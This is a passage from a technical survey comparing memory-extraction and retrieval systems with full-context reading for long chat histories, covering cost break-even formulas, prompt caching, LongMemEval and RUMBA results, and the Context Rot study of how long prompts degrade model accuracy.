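Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit turned the cost comparison into a formula in March 2026. Their memory system, built on Mem0, used GPT-5-nano to extract facts and gave the 20 closest facts to GPT-5-mini, which answered. They compared it with two models that read the whole transcript:

| Benchmark | Average history | Memory system | Full context, GPT-5-mini | Full context, GPT-OSS-120B |
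|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 15,966 tokens | 57.7% | 92.9% | 81.7% |
| PersonaMem v2 | 22,997 tokens | 62.5% | 69.8% | 60.5% |
| LongMemEval | 101,601 tokens | 49.0% | 82.4% | 48.2% |

With GPT-5-mini as the reader for both methods, full context scored about 35 points higher than the memory system on LoCoMo and 33 points higher on LongMemEval. The gap was only 7 points on PersonaMem v2, which tests whether answers fit a user's lasting preferences and habits. Such facts fit easily into short sentences. The memory system's narrow wins over GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, are not a fair test of the methods because the two used different readers.

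Their examples of errors show what extraction lost. When asked how many days passed between two museum visits, the memory system answered zero instead of seven, and the store held only an interest in art-themed day trips. The store recorded yoga twice a week but missed a later change to three times. When asked for the user's previous occupation, the system answered that the user had managed interns at a startup, because the store had that activity but not the job title, marketing specialist.

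The cost model compares the total cost of asking *N* questions about the same history:

full context: C(N) = C_first + (N − 1) × C_cached

memory: C(N) = C_write + N × C_read

C_first is the cost of the first full-context answer, and C_cached is the cost of each later one, when the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for the repeated transcript. C_write is the single cost of extracting the facts, and C_read is the cost of an answer from retrieved facts. For a 101,601-token history, the totals per user are:

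| Questions | Memory | Full context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.0450 | $0.0265 |
| 5 | $0.0502 | $0.0408 |
| 10 | $0.0568 | $0.0588 |
| 20 | $0.0700 | $0.0947 |

The four costs follow from the table. Each extra question adds ($0.0700 − $0.0450) / 19 = $0.0013 with memory and ($0.0947 − $0.0265) / 19 = $0.0036 with full context. C_first is $0.0265, and C_write is $0.0450 − $0.0013 = $0.0437. Setting the two totals equal gives

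N = (C_write − C_first + C_cached) / (C_cached − C_read) = (0.0437 − 0.0265 + 0.0036) / (0.0036 − 0.0013) ≈ 9

so the memory system becomes cheaper at the tenth question. The break-even point is 13 questions for a history of 30,000 tokens and 9 for one of 500,000. It changes little because the cost of extraction and the cost of rereading both grow with the history.

Extraction costs more than reading the full transcript once, even with a cheaper model. For each history, GPT-5-nano processed about 245,000 input tokens, more than twice the length of the transcript, and generated about 83,000 output tokens, which cost several times as much per token.

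### Whether the cache survives between sessions

The break-even point of ten assumes that every question after the first gets the caching discount. According to OpenAI's caching guide, the provider saves the intermediate results, called key-value states, that the model computes for each token at the beginning of a prompt. When another request starts with exactly the same text, the model loads these results and processes only the new text at the end. The transcript therefore has to come first and the question last. If a program puts today's date at the top, nothing after it can match the saved copy once the date changes. Caching changes cost and delay but should not affect accuracy, because the model still uses the whole transcript.

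Providers keep these states for a short time. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a default lifetime of 5 minutes, counted from the start of the last request that used the entry, or an hour at a higher price. OpenAI guarantees at least 30 minutes for its newer models and offers 12 hours, but charges 2.5 times the normal input price to store the text for that long. GPT-5-mini, the model in the cost calculation, is older and isn't on OpenAI's list of models with retention of up to 24 hours. Without that option, entries typically last 5 to 10 minutes of inactivity, and at most an hour.

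*Keeping the Cache Warm Pays* (Khailo, 2026) measured how long the caches last in practice. With a 100,000-token prompt, Anthropic's cache was always intact after 5 minutes and always gone after 6. DeepSeek's was gone by about 10 minutes. OpenAI's was intact in about half the samples after 15 to 20 minutes and in none after 30. Google's hit or missed unpredictably at every gap between requests.

A program can save money during short pauses by resending the prompt before the cache entry expires. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to write text to the cache and 0.1 times to read it back on most models, so one lapse costs as much as 12.5 refreshes. At one refresh every 4 minutes, the method stops saving money after about 46 minutes, which makes it suitable for a user's lunch break but not for an overnight gap.

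Someone who talks to an assistant once a day therefore pays full price for the first question of each day. If ten questions come on ten different days, full context costs 10 × $0.0265 = $0.265 and memory costs $0.0568. The memory system is then cheaper from the second question onward. If all the questions come in one sitting, the published threshold of ten is right. Most use falls between these cases, so the cost comparison depends as much on the number of sittings as on the number of questions.

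*KV-LTM* (November 2026) proposes removing this problem by storing the key-value states of every session permanently alongside the text. It has no accuracy results yet, and it works only if the reader model stays the same, because a different model can't use the stored states.

### Costs in a conversation that keeps growing

The March calculation also assumes a finished history, while real histories grow with use. In August, Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026) tested growing histories in *Total Recall at What Cost?* They ran synthetic conversations of up to 400 turns through three memory systems and a baseline that re-sent the whole transcript at every turn. They used two small open-weight models, each at two levels of reasoning effort.

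The number of turns before a memory system became cheaper than the full transcript varied widely. Mastra Observational Memory, which rewrites its notes only after a certain number of tokens have built up, was cheaper from the start in some settings and after at most 86 turns in the others. Mem0 broke even between turn 0 and turn 342. Hindsight took at least 60 turns and in some settings never became cheaper. At the extremes, the full transcript cost 12.7 times as much as a memory system, and Hindsight cost 3.3 times as much as the transcript.

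ConvoMem predicts the cost per turn from message length and conversation length alone. The predictions are off by 3–7% for the transcript and a fixed window of recent turns, but by 18–69% for the memory systems, because their internal logic determines when they call a model and how much they rewrite. A formula with a single write cost can't account for this variation, so the threshold of ten applies to one configuration of Mem0, not to memory systems in general.

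The cheapest systems did not answer well. Accuracy on 665 LoCoMo questions ranged from 21% to 54% across all systems and settings. There is no full-context score from the same models for comparison.

### Current prices

Token prices for the cheapest models have fallen quickly. GPT-5-mini cost $0.25 per million input tokens in the March calculation. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, then its cheapest model of that generation, by about 80% to $0.20, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). OpenAI lists its successor, GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10.

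Cheaper tokens alone don't move the break-even point between memory and full context, because both methods buy them. The ratios between prices matter more. OpenAI's current list gives GPT-6.2 Sol, a stronger model, as $2 per million input tokens, $10 per million output tokens, $2.50 to store text in the cache for 30 minutes and $0.10 to read it back. Reading from the cache thus costs a twentieth of the normal price, instead of the tenth that Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit assumed. Their token counts give new break-even points if the newer models use as many tokens as the old ones:

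| Extracts the facts | Answers the questions | Memory is cheaper from question (all in one sitting) | Memory is cheaper from question (one a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini | 10 | 2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6.2 Sol | 134 | 7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1 | 1 |

When the same model extracts memories and answers questions, extraction costs about 6.5 times as much as reading the transcript once, and the deeper cache discount makes rereading so cheap that memory takes 134 questions to break even. When a model at a twentieth of the price does the extraction, memory is cheaper from the first question.

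The cheap extractor lowers accuracy. Peng (2026), in *MemoryTax*, built Mem0 stores with three models and had each model answer 152 questions about one LoCoMo conversation from every store. Claude Opus 5.5, a strong Anthropic model, scored 95% from its own store, 81% from the store GPT-6 Luna wrote, and 95% from the full transcript. GPT-6 Luna scored 92% from the full transcript. On this conversation, having the cheap model read everything was therefore more accurate than having the expensive model read the cheap model's notes. It also cost less, at $0.0019 per answer. These results come from a single run on a short conversation, but the 11-point gap between the two approaches is about 17 questions.

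Peng found much later break-even points, at 372 questions with GPT-4o mini, 545 with GPT-6 Luna and 596 with Claude Opus 5.5. These figures were higher because the same model wrote and read the store and Mem0 processed the conversation one turn at a time. Mem0 also retrieved 200 facts per question instead of 20, so its answers were not much cheaper than full context. Full-context answers with Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.117 each, almost exactly the uncached price of the 28,900 tokens in each prompt. At Anthropic's current price for cached text, those tokens would cost about $0.006, far less than the $0.074 that each Mem0 answer cost, so this configuration of Mem0 would never pay for itself on questions asked in one sitting.

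Lower prices raise the thresholds of Pakhomov and colleagues. A budget per answer that covered 30 conversations at GPT-5.6 Luna's $0.20 covers about 60 at GPT-6 Luna's $0.10. But some providers now charge more per token for long prompts. GPT-6 Luna's input price doubles for them. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, costs $0.10 per million input tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and $0.50 for longer ones. Without caching, reading a 100,000-token transcript costs 1 cent, and reading a 110,000-token transcript costs 5.5 cents. By the Salesforce estimate, a user who chats for an hour a day would reach 100,000 tokens after about four weeks.

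Delay also depends on the cache. In Khailo's tests with prompts of about 100,000 tokens, the first word arrived after 2.9 seconds from Anthropic, 4.4 from OpenAI and 5.4 from DeepSeek when the cache had expired, and after 1.3 to 2.0 seconds when it hadn't. Users therefore wait longer on the first question of each sitting, when the cache has expired. Khailo's times don't include the rest of the answer, so they are not directly comparable with the 23 seconds Pakhomov and colleagues measured for a much longer history.

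## LongMemEval: how the result changes with the model that reads

On ConvoMem, replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with the cheaper Flash Lite lowered full-context accuracy by as much as 31 points. LongMemEval results show the reader's effect across many more models, because many teams have run the benchmark and some compared full context with retrieval for several readers.

Wu and colleagues built the benchmark in two sizes. In the S version, each question comes with about 50 sessions, or 115,000 tokens. In the M version it comes with 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens, too many for a 1-million-token context window, so full-context tests use S. The 500 questions are of six types:

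| Type | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single session, user | 70 | How long is my daily commute to work? |
| Single session, assistant | 56 | Which romantic restaurant in Rome did you recommend? |
| Single session, preference | 30 | Suggest accessories for my photography setup (the user owns a Sony camera) |
| Multi-session | 133 | How many musical instruments do I own? |
| Temporal | 133 | How many months have passed since my last museum visit with a friend? |
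| Knowledge update | 78 | Where did I go on my most recent family trip? |

Thirty of the 500 questions rest on a false premise, and the correct response is to point that out. For example, one asks how many fish are in the user's 30-gallon tank, but the user has mentioned only a 10-gallon and a 20-gallon tank.

A language model drafted the questions from invented user profiles, and human experts filtered and rewrote them. The model then simulated the chats that contain the evidence, with instructions to reveal each fact in passing. For example, the simulated user mentions a new car while asking for help with car insurance. Wu and colleagues placed these sessions at random among unrelated ones, some of them simulated and the rest taken from ShareGPT and UltraChat, two public collections of user-assistant chats.

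### The 2024 result

Wu and colleagues tested models on the evidence sessions alone and on the whole S history. GPT-4o's score fell from 87.0% to 60.6%, and Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The reported declines of 30% to 60% are relative to the first score, so GPT-4o's 30% decline is a loss of 26 points. Telling the models to take notes before answering raised GPT-4o's score on the whole history to 64.0% but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's to 28.6%. Without notes, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 45.4% on the whole history, so a larger model did not always do better on long prompts.

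Retrieval worked better at the time. GPT-4o answered 72.0% of questions correctly when it read the ten best search results from the M version, even though that history is 13 times as long as the one it had read whole. The best amount of retrieved text also depended on the model reading it. Llama 3.1 8B got sharply worse beyond 3,000 retrieved tokens, while GPT-4o was still improving at more than 20,000.

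### One change at a time

Comparisons between memory systems often change the reader, the embedding model and the memory method at the same time. *MemDelta* (Wang, 2026) changed one component at a time on the S version. Its retrieval baseline cuts the transcript into chunks of about 512 tokens, stores them unchanged and gives the reader the ten most similar to the question, or about 5,000 tokens. GPT-4o-mini scored 2.2% with no history and 3.2% with randomly chosen chunks, so guessing contributes almost nothing to the scores.

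| Reader | Questions | Retrieval | Full context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 500 | 47.2% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | first 100 | 56.0% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet | first 300 | 44.7% | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet, history cut to 47,000 tokens | first 100 | 61.0% | 38.0% |

A test with only one of these readers would have found a tie, a clear win for full context or a clear win for retrieval, depending on the reader. However, the rows cover different questions. The benchmark file is sorted by type, and Gemini was tested on the first 100 questions, of which 70 are about single facts from the user and 30 span several sessions. Its result therefore covers no temporal, preference or update questions. The difference between readers is still probably real, because on 88 of those 100 questions GPT-4o-mini scored 61.4% with retrieval and 60.2% with full context, while Gemini gained 14 points from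 full context.

Wang checked the differences with McNemar's test, which ignores every question that both methods got right or both got wrong. Suppose *b* questions went only to the first method and *c* only to the second. If the methods were equally good, each of these would be a coin flip, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be

p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ

where n = b + c, m is the smaller of *b* and *c*, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *n*. Chanhnourack (2026), in *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, whose company develops a memory product called Archivist, gives counts that show how it behaves. Two readers that split their disagreements 13 to 10 give p = 0.68, which is no evidence of a difference. A split of 23 to 3 gives p = 0.00009.

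For GPT-4o-mini, full context led by 13 questions (p = 0.34). Together these figures imply that the methods disagreed on roughly 160 to 190 of the 500 questions, so each answered at least 70 that the other missed, despite their similar totals. A system that always picked the correct answer when either method had it would have scored about 65%.

Claude Sonnet's low full-context score came mostly from refusals. On 188 of 300 questions (63%), it replied that the conversation contained no such information. When asked for the name of the user's Spotify playlist, "Summer Vibes", all three readers answered correctly from retrieved chunks. Given the whole transcript, the other two still answered correctly, but Sonnet replied that it had no information about the user's playlists. Cutting the history to 47,000 tokens reduced the refusals to 41%. Wang concludes that Sonnet loses track of details as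 the prompt grows. Refusals don't explain all of the errors, since Sonnet seldom refused preference questions and still got 83% of them wrong.

Replacing only the embedding model, MiniLM, a small open model, with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small raised the score of retrieval with GPT-4o-mini from 47.2% to 53.4% (p = 0.004). On the commute question, for example, MiniLM's search returned a passage that mentions "an hour each way" in a different context, and the reader gave that as the answer. OpenAI's embeddings found the passage where the user says 45 minutes.

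Switching from MiniLM to OpenAI's embeddings also reversed a comparison with Mem0. On the 88 questions where Mem0 ran successfully, it scored 72.7%, while retrieval scored 61.4% with MiniLM and 73.9% with OpenAI's embeddings. Building each Mem0 store took about two hours and cost at least $0.50, while embedding the raw chunks took a minute and cost one cent. Wang left out 12 questions on which Mem0 crashed or returned nothing, which may slightly favor Mem0.

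Wang also had the reader keep its own notes, limited to 4,096 tokens and updated after every session. This method scored 42.0% on the first 100 questions. Wang compares that score with retrieval's 47.2% on all 500, but the first 100 are easier than average for retrieval, so the notes did worse relative to retrieval than this comparison suggests. The notes scored 3.3% on multi-session questions.

### Facts that change

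GPT-4o-mini's scores by question type show where each method gains:

| Type | Questions | Retrieval, MiniLM | Retrieval, OpenAI embeddings | Full context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single session, user | 70 | 75.7% | 87.1% | 70.0% |
| Single session, assistant | 56 | 89.3% | 83.9% | 80.4% |
| Single session, preference | 30 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 13.3% |
| Temporal | 133 | 30.1% | 40.6% | 34.6% |
| Knowledge update | 78 | 62.8% | 62.8% | 71.8% |
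| Multi-session | 133 | 24.1% | 35.3% | 36.8% |

Retrieval does better when one session holds the answer. Full context leads by nine points on knowledge updates, and better embeddings did not narrow that gap. On multi-session questions, full context is well ahead of retrieval with MiniLM embeddings but only two questions ahead of retrieval with OpenAI's.

Nine points on 78 questions is only seven questions. By McNemar's test, a lead of seven would be significant only if retrieval alone got at most one question right. Other teams' results help to show which of the leads are dependable. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mnemis*, and *KITE* (2026), a paper from the memory company Memoket, both ran full context and plain retrieval as baselines for their own systems:

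| Test | Reader | Updates: full context | Updates: retrieval | Multi-session: full context | Multi-session: retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, OpenAI embeddings | GPT-4o-mini | 71.8% | 62.8% | 36.8% | 35.3% |
| Tang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 78.2% | 70.5% | 38.3% | 47.4% |
| Tang and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini | 76.9% | 80.8% | 51.1% | 54.9% |
| *KITE* | GPT-4.1-mini | 76.9% | 67.9% | 45.1% | 48.9% |

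Retrieval scored higher overall in all four comparisons, by 3.6 to 12.2 points. Full context did better on update questions in three of the four, by eight or nine points. Retrieval led on multi-session questions, also in three of the four. Having all the evidence in the prompt doesn't help much if the model misses some of it while counting across 50 sessions.

The full transcript has an advantage when a fact has changed, because the history then contains at least two answers and a search can match either one. If a search for the most recent family trip returns the session about Hawaii but misses the later one about Paris, the reader has a clear answer and no sign that anything is missing. It therefore makes a confident mistake, whereas on an ordinary question with missing evidence it often says that it doesn't know. The full transcript always includes the later statement, in date order. The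 reader can also check that nothing after Paris changes the answer, which it can't do with only ten chunks.

Ding and Wu (2026), in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, tested updating directly in September. They wrote 56 histories of about 22 sessions each and asked four questions about each one. Half of the questions concern a real change. The other half concern something that only looks like a change, such as a teammate helping on a project without becoming its owner, or an old log that shows an outdated setting. A system that always trusts the latest mention would therefore fail often. Gemini 3 Flash answered all the questions:

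| What the reader received | All questions | New evidence in one session | New evidence split across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold sessions only | 93.3% | 94.3% | 89.6% |
| Whole history | 88.8% | 90.9% | 81.2% |
| Plain retrieval of sessions | 68.3% | 79.0% | 29.2% |
| Retrieval with session order and dates | 68.8% | 78.4% | 33.3% |

In 12 of the histories, one session gives the reason for a change and another gives the new value. For example, a user might say that they are leaving their gym and name the new one a week later. The reader gave the correct current value in 8 of the 12 cases with the whole history and in 1 with plain retrieval. These 12 histories account for more than half of the gap between the two methods. Adding dates to the retrieved sessions hardly helped, because the search usually hadn't found both sessions. With the gold sessions, the same reader got 11 of the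 12 right.

A-Mem, the note-writing system that did badly with small reader models on LoCoMo, scored 88.4% here, nearly matching full context. Mem0 scored 41.5%. Ding and Wu's histories are fairly short and few, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but a 20-point difference between full context and plain retrieval is too large to be due to chance.

### Matched and unmatched readers

Many published comparisons give the whole transcript to a strong model and the retrieved text to a cheap one. *RUMBA* (Shevtsova, Glebkina and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark that can be used to measure how much this matters. It contains 85 long Russian conversations, in which people wrote the user's side and an AI model replied, and a machine-translated English version. The dialogues average about 340,000 characters and come with 1,543 questions. Seven models read the dialogues whole. Six retrieval systems,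 from plain search of the original messages to Mem0 and graph memories, all passed their results to GPT-4.1-mini.

| Comparison | Full-context lead, English | Full-context lead, Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Average of seven full-context readers against average of six retrieval systems | +15.1 points | +11.9 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini in both, average of six retrieval systems | +8.6 points | +4.3 points |
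| GPT-4.1-mini in both, plain retrieval only | −2.5 points | −8.8 points |

Using the same reader for both methods removes almost half of the English gap and more than half of the Russian one. The rest of each gap comes from averaging plain retrieval with much weaker systems, such as Mem0's graph version, which scored 35%. Compared with plain retrieval alone, full context is level in English, where the 2.5-point difference is within the margin of error, but clearly behind in Russian.

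Even so, retrieval may not beat full context with a stronger reader. GPT-4.1-mini is one of the weaker full-context readers in this test, scoring 62.9% in English, compared with 69.1% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 82.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 84.0% for GPT-5.4. Shevtsova and colleagues did not give retrieved text to these stronger models, so we can't tell from this test whether retrieval would have helped or hurt them. Sonnet 4.6's score shows that the refusals Wang saw are not a fixed trait of Claude models. Wang identifies the model only as Claude Sonnet, so it may be an older release.

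### Full-context scores for stronger readers

The 2024 declines no longer describe the best readers. On the S version, GPT-5-mini scored 82.4% from full histories in Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit's March 2026 cost comparison, although GPT-OSS-120B scored 48.2%. *Chain-of-Memory* (January 2026) reports 89.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which appears to be the highest published full-context score on S. That is close to the 92.4% GPT-4o reached in 2024 when it was given only the evidence sessions and told to take notes. There seem to be no published full-context scores for Claude Fable 5.2 or the GPT-6 models, which are at least a generation newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro and would probably score higher.

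Weaker open models still gain from a shorter prompt. *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (October 2026) tested a Qwen, a Llama, a GLM and a Mistral model on LongMemEval. They scored between 19.2% and 38.0% with full context and between 41.6% and 57.6% with a hybrid method of selecting context. The Mistral model also scored 66.4% when given only the most recent part of the history, which is hard to explain because the benchmark scatters its evidence at random and the other three models scored between 7.6% and 16.0% under the same condition.

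*OmniMemBench* (November 2026) tests a newer reader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on conversations that include images, audio and video. The model scored 75.0% with full context, while plain retrieval scored 59.4%. Full context had its largest leads on summaries (64.2% against 20.5%) and on updates, which agrees with the results above. Retrieval was better at looking up single facts (98.0% against 81.6%). Two smaller Qwen models scored below plain retrieval overall, even with full context.

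Retrieval also improves with a better reader, so a high full-context score alone doesn't show that full context is better than retrieval. For each S question, Chanhnourack gave eight readers the same retrieved text, made up of at most 16 sessions and a computed index of the evidence. Claude Opus 5 answered 479 of 500 questions correctly in one run and 475 in another. Grok 4.6 answered 476 correctly, Kimi K3 465, DeepSeek V4 Pro 436, and a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model 93. The readers' tools and extra instructions varied, and a technical fault may have affected Nemotron, so the spread doesn't come only from differences between the models.

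A further test with GPT-6.1 Sol shows how missing evidence limits a strong reader. With at most ten retrieved sessions and no index, it answered 454 of the 500 questions correctly (90.8%). When those sessions included all the labelled evidence, it answered 443 of 466 questions correctly (95.1%). When some evidence was missing, it answered 11 of 34 correctly. In the terms of the earlier formula, *r* was about 0.93 and *u*(chunks) about 0.95. Gemini 2.5 Pro's full-context score of 89.2% is slightly below the 90.8% from this fairly simple search, but the comparison is only rough because the scores come from different tests and Chanhnourack developed the retrieval system on these same 500 questions. The larger package of 16 sessions and the index raised GPT-6.1 Sol's total to 474, and 18 of its 23 newly correct answers were on questions where the ten sessions had lacked some evidence.

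### How much the scores can move

Two teams can get very different results from the same model on the same benchmark. With full context, GPT-4.1-mini scored 56.8% in *KITE* and 65.6% in Tang and colleagues' test, although the same model also graded the answers in both. The difference is 44 questions, of which 38 are temporal. On temporal questions, the scores were 31.6% and 60.2%. The two prompts may have presented the dates, or the instructions for using them, differently. This gap is larger than most of the differences between methods in this section, so comparisons within one test are much more reliable than comparisons across tests.

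Scores on the smaller categories are very noisy. Each of the 30 preference questions is worth 3.3 points, and a score of 30% on them has a margin of error of about 16 points. With full context, GPT-4.1-mini scored 36.7% on these questions in *KITE* (11 correct) and 16.7% in Tang and colleagues' test (5 correct). On all 500 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 4 points.

Chanhnourack measured how much the judge affects the score. When GPT-4o regraded the same 500 answers from Claude Opus 5, three verdicts changed and the total fell from 479 to 478. A different judge, GLM-5.3, agreed with GPT-4o on 493 of the 500. Small differences between judges can change the order of systems near the top. Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-6.1 Sol by 479 to 474 when GPT-4o was the judge, but lost by 469 to 471 when Claude Sonnet 5.5 was. The reversal came entirely from the 30 questions with a false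 premise, where judges disagree about answers that correct the premise and then answer anyway.

Disagreements of this size are too small to explain Wang's 31-question gain from better embeddings, or Claude Sonnet's larger drop with full context. But Wang's judge was GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, and its prompt included only the reference answer and the response, not the question. The judge's mistakes would cancel out between two methods only if it made them equally often for both.

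The answer key has errors too. One reference answer gives 15 weeks between two events that are 81 days apart, which is less than 12 weeks. Another counts a workshop that the user describes as already attended, although it is dated after the question. Chanhnourack found one clear error and seven disputable answers, but checked only the questions that one reader had failed, so these counts don't give an error rate for the whole benchmark.

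The filler causes a different kind of problem because it comes from other people's chats. If a borrowed chat mentions another commute or another family trip, the history contains a second answer that the benchmark's makers did not intend. The maintainers released a cleaned version in September 2025 to remove such interference. Papers don't always state which version they used, so a comparison may mix scores from both.

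Borrowed filler may also make retrieval easier than it would be in practice. Most of the sessions have nothing to do with the invented user, so a search for that user's guitar finds few similar sessions to confuse with the right one. A real person talks about the same job, friends and hobbies for months, so the search has to choose among many similar sessions. In *RUMBA*, where one person wrote each user's side of the conversation, 53% of the sessions contain evidence for at least one question. Plain retrieval still did well there with GPT-4.1-mini as the reader.

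## The Context Rot study: why long prompts are harder to read

A full LongMemEval transcript contains the evidence needed to answer its question, yet most models answer better when given only that evidence. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) is the best-known study of this effect. Hong, Troynikov and Huber tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that accuracy fell as prompts grew. Chroma makes a database for retrieval systems, and the news site The Decoder pointed out in *Yet another study finds that overloading LLMs with information leads to worse results* that the company benefits when models need help finding information. The experiments are still informative because most of them keep the question fixed and change only the text around the answer.

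### Needles and distractors

Researchers usually test how well models read long prompts by hiding one sentence (the needle) in a long text (the haystack) and asking about it. *Context rot* (Lee, 2025) describes an early version by Greg Kamradt, whose needle recommended eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park. In late 2023, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1 did worse on this test as the text grew. By 2025 leading models scored almost perfectly, but Hong and colleagues considered the test too easy because the question and the needle usually share their main words.

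Context Rot used one question for a haystack of essays by the investor Paul Graham and another for a haystack of research papers. Each question had eight needles, some worded much like the question and others only loosely related to it. The cosine similarity between question and needle ranged from 0.445 to 0.775 for the essays and from 0.521 to 0.829 for the papers. Each needle was tested at 11 positions in prompts of eight lengths, and the study made 194,480 model calls in total.

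With short prompts, the stronger models found even the needles that least resembled the question. With longer prompts, scores fell, and they fell faster for those needles. The question and the needle stayed the same at every length, so the added text must have caused the decline.

The next test added distractors. The question asks for the best writing advice the speaker got from a college classmate, and the needle gives it: write every week. Hong and colleagues wrote four sentences that come close:

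- the best tip from a college professor
- the worst advice from the college classmate
- the best advice from a classmate in high school
- advice that the speaker once thought was the classmate's best, "but not anymore"

One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the harm grew with prompt length. In one set of prompts, the wrong answers came most often from two distractors, one about the classmate's worst advice and one about a high-school classmate. When they failed, Claude models tended to say they could find no answer, while GPT models most often gave a distractor's answer with confidence.

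Long chat histories contain many sentences like these. Advice the speaker no longer believes is like a mention of a gym the user has left or a commute from before a move, and the number of such outdated details grows with the number of sessions. The UtilMem benchmark tests them in dialogue by adding misleading sessions alongside complete evidence.

### 300 tokens against 113,000

Hong and colleagues also used LongMemEval. They took the 344 knowledge-update, temporal and multi-session questions, dropped 38 that were ambiguous or unanswerable, and gave the remaining 306 to the models in two forms. The full prompts averaged about 113,000 tokens, while the focused prompts contained only the passages needed for the answer and averaged about 300. GPT-4.1 graded the answers and agreed with human graders more than 99% of the time on a sample.

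Models from all four families (Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen) scored much higher on the focused prompts. Hong and colleagues chart the scores but give no percentages in their text. PromptHub, a company that sells prompt-management software, reads the charts as showing the largest gap for Claude and the best results for Gemini. For a rough idea of the gap's size, GPT-4o lost 26 points in Wu and colleagues' earlier test.

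Refusals caused much of the gap for Claude. One question asks how many days passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history did not give the dates, but they were in the prompt, and the answer was six days. Wang found the same behavior in Claude Sonnet on the same benchmark. A refusal may be less harmful to a user than a wrong number, since it is easier to notice. Letting models reason before answering raised their scores on both kinds of prompt but did not close the gap.

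Like other oracle tests, the comparison shows the most that retrieval could gain. One question asks how many days the user took social media breaks in total. The focused prompt in *Cleaned Version of LongMemEval*, the data that Chroma used, has 244 tokens, and the model only has to add up the breaks to get 17 days. A real search would first have to find every break.

Chroma's choice of questions also favors a large gap. The study left out LongMemEval's single-session questions, and Huang and colleagues found on LoCoMo that unneeded sessions hardly affect single-hop questions.

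### How attention spreads over a long prompt

Hong and colleagues do not explain why long prompts are harder to read. The usual explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a model takes information from earlier tokens. Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind, cited in The Decoder, said a model has to divide its attention across the whole input. Anthropic's researchers, quoted by Lee, describe an "attention budget" that every added token reduces.

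A calculation with one attention head shows how this could work. An attention head is a part of the model that scores each token in the prompt for its relevance to the step at hand. A function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of token i = e^(score of i) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens

The head then combines information from the tokens in proportion to their shares. Suppose one evidence token scores 8 and N unrelated tokens each score 0. Each unrelated token adds e⁰ = 1 to the denominator, so the evidence token's share is e⁸ / (e⁸ + N), where e⁸ is about 2,981.

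| Other tokens in the prompt | Score of the evidence | Share of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unrelated | 8 | 75% |
| 100,000 unrelated | 8 | 3% |
| 1,000 unrelated and 20 near-matches scoring 7 | 8 | 12% |
| 100,000 unrelated | 12.6 | 75% |
| 100,000 unrelated and 20 near-matches scoring 11.6 | 12.6 | 12% |

In the third row, each near-match adds e⁷, or about 1,097. Twenty of them therefore reduce the evidence's share as much as some 22,000 unrelated tokens would.

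The last two rows suggest that better training can more easily make up for a longer prompt than for near-matches. A head that scores the evidence 4.6 points higher makes up for a prompt 100 times as long, because e^4.6 is about 100. But a head that responds more strongly to the evidence will probably respond more strongly to near-matches too, and if their scores rise together, the evidence is back at 12%. To do better, the head has to widen the gap between their scores, for example by distinguishing a college classmate from a high school classmate.

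Real models do far better than this illustration of one head with fixed scores. They have many layers with many heads in each, so one head can respond to a name while another responds to a date. Later layers work on the results of earlier ones, which lets a model narrow its search in stages. A model that reasons before it answers can copy the evidence into its reasoning and work from the copy.

The calculation also conflicts with two of Chroma's results. Adding the 20 near-matches to the prompt with 100,000 unrelated tokens lowers the share only from 2.9% to 2.4%, whereas Hong and colleagues found that distractors did more harm in longer prompts. They also found that all 18 models did better when the sentences of the haystack were in random order. Shuffling doesn't change the number of tokens, so dilution can't be the whole explanation. The strong links between neighbouring sentences in a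 coherent essay might matter, but nobody has shown that they are the cause.

### Position and wording

Early research focused on where the evidence appeared in the prompt. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that models did worse when the important information was in the middle of the prompt than at the beginning or end. In a long dialogue, this would mean that a model recalls the first and latest sessions best. Kamradt's needle test showed a similar pattern for GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1.

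The pattern had weakened by 2025. Hong and colleagues found no notable difference between their 11 needle positions, and Hong repeated this in a talk that hamel.dev's *P6* (2025) summarizes. Position still mattered when models had to copy up to 10,000 repetitions of a word such as "apple" with one different word among them. The models most often put the different word in the right place when it came near the beginning. Claude Opus 4 did not attempt 2.89% of these tasks and GPT-4.1 did not attempt 2.55%.

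Wording is a larger problem. Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *NoLiMa*, wrote needles that share no important words with the question. A needle might say that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might be which character has been to Dresden. The model has to connect the two through its own knowledge that the opera house is in Dresden. Lee gives these scores:

| Model | Short prompt | 32,000 tokens |
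|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 48% |
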